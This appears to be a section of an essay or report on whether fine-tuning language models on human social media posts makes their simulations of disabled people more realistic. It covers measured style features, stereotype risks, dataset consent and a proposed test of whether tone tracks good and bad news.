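Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, can change habits that prompts leave alone. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the 2026 experiment, on human social media posts. The table shows some of the features they measured:

| Feature | Human posts | GPT-4o-mini | After fine-tuning |
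|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length in characters | 140 | 230 | 150 |
| Emojis | 0.0074 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| Offensive words | 0.021 | 0.0085 | 0.022 |
| Misspelled words | 0.017 | 0.0063 | 0.016 |
| Hashtags | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

Everything in the table except hashtags moved close to the human level, so the polished style of ordinary GPT-4o-mini can evidently be changed. But these are surface features, and a fine-tuned model could make human-like spelling mistakes and still mention accessibility in every post.

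Fine-tuning may also change what models express, though the evidence is weaker. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that training on social media data usually brought models' answers closer to human opinions. One Qwen model's score improved by 8 points, from −34.87 to −26.87, but the standard deviation was 11.90 points. A model that already did well did not improve.

*Eeyore* (2025) comes closest to fine-tuning on disabled people's own language. It trains a post-trained model to simulate people with depression, using pairs of responses with preferences generated first by a model and then by experts. This targets the tendency to make everyone sound healthy. However, the experts decide what depression sounds like, and their idea of a typical patient may itself be a stereotype.

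No one seems to have fine-tuned a model on writing by people with a range of disabilities and then repeated the comparison with a generic persona. The 1,249 Reddit posts that Bombieri and colleagues released would be an obvious dataset to start with, but using them would be risky because the filter kept only posts that mention the writer's disability. A model trained on them would learn to mention it every time. The posters also wrote for their own communities and did not agree to have their writing used to train a model to imitate them.

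### Would realism just mean gloom?

A model fine-tuned on those posts would probably sound sadder, too. A company testing its website would then get a simulated blind customer who is always exhausted instead of always grateful. That would replace an inspiring stereotype with a tragic one, which is older and arguably more harmful. The tragic stereotype may already appear in other tasks, such as the survey experiment in which a disability lowered the simulated person's life satisfaction.

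Bombieri and colleagues want models to represent the full range of emotions, rather than produce gloomier text. They criticise current methods because these correct the portrayal of a whole category, even though people within it differ. A single corrected tone for all disabled people would still be wrong for many of them.

Matching the average is therefore a poor target. Two models simulating disabled people could both write positive posts 47% of the time, like the Reddit authors. One might vary the mood at random, while the other writes a happy post about a new job and an angry one about a cancelled benefit. Only the second is realistic, but counting positive posts would not reveal the difference.

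Researchers could check this by giving a blind persona and a generic one the same fifty pieces of good news and fifty pieces of bad news. The difference in tone between good and bad news should be about as large for the blind persona as for the generic one. For example, both should sound annoyed about a late parcel.

Depression is the hardest case because a realistic post may express suicidal thoughts, as one of the Reddit excerpts in the paper does. A developer has good reason to stop a public chatbot from writing such a post, but a program that trains counsellors may need to write one.
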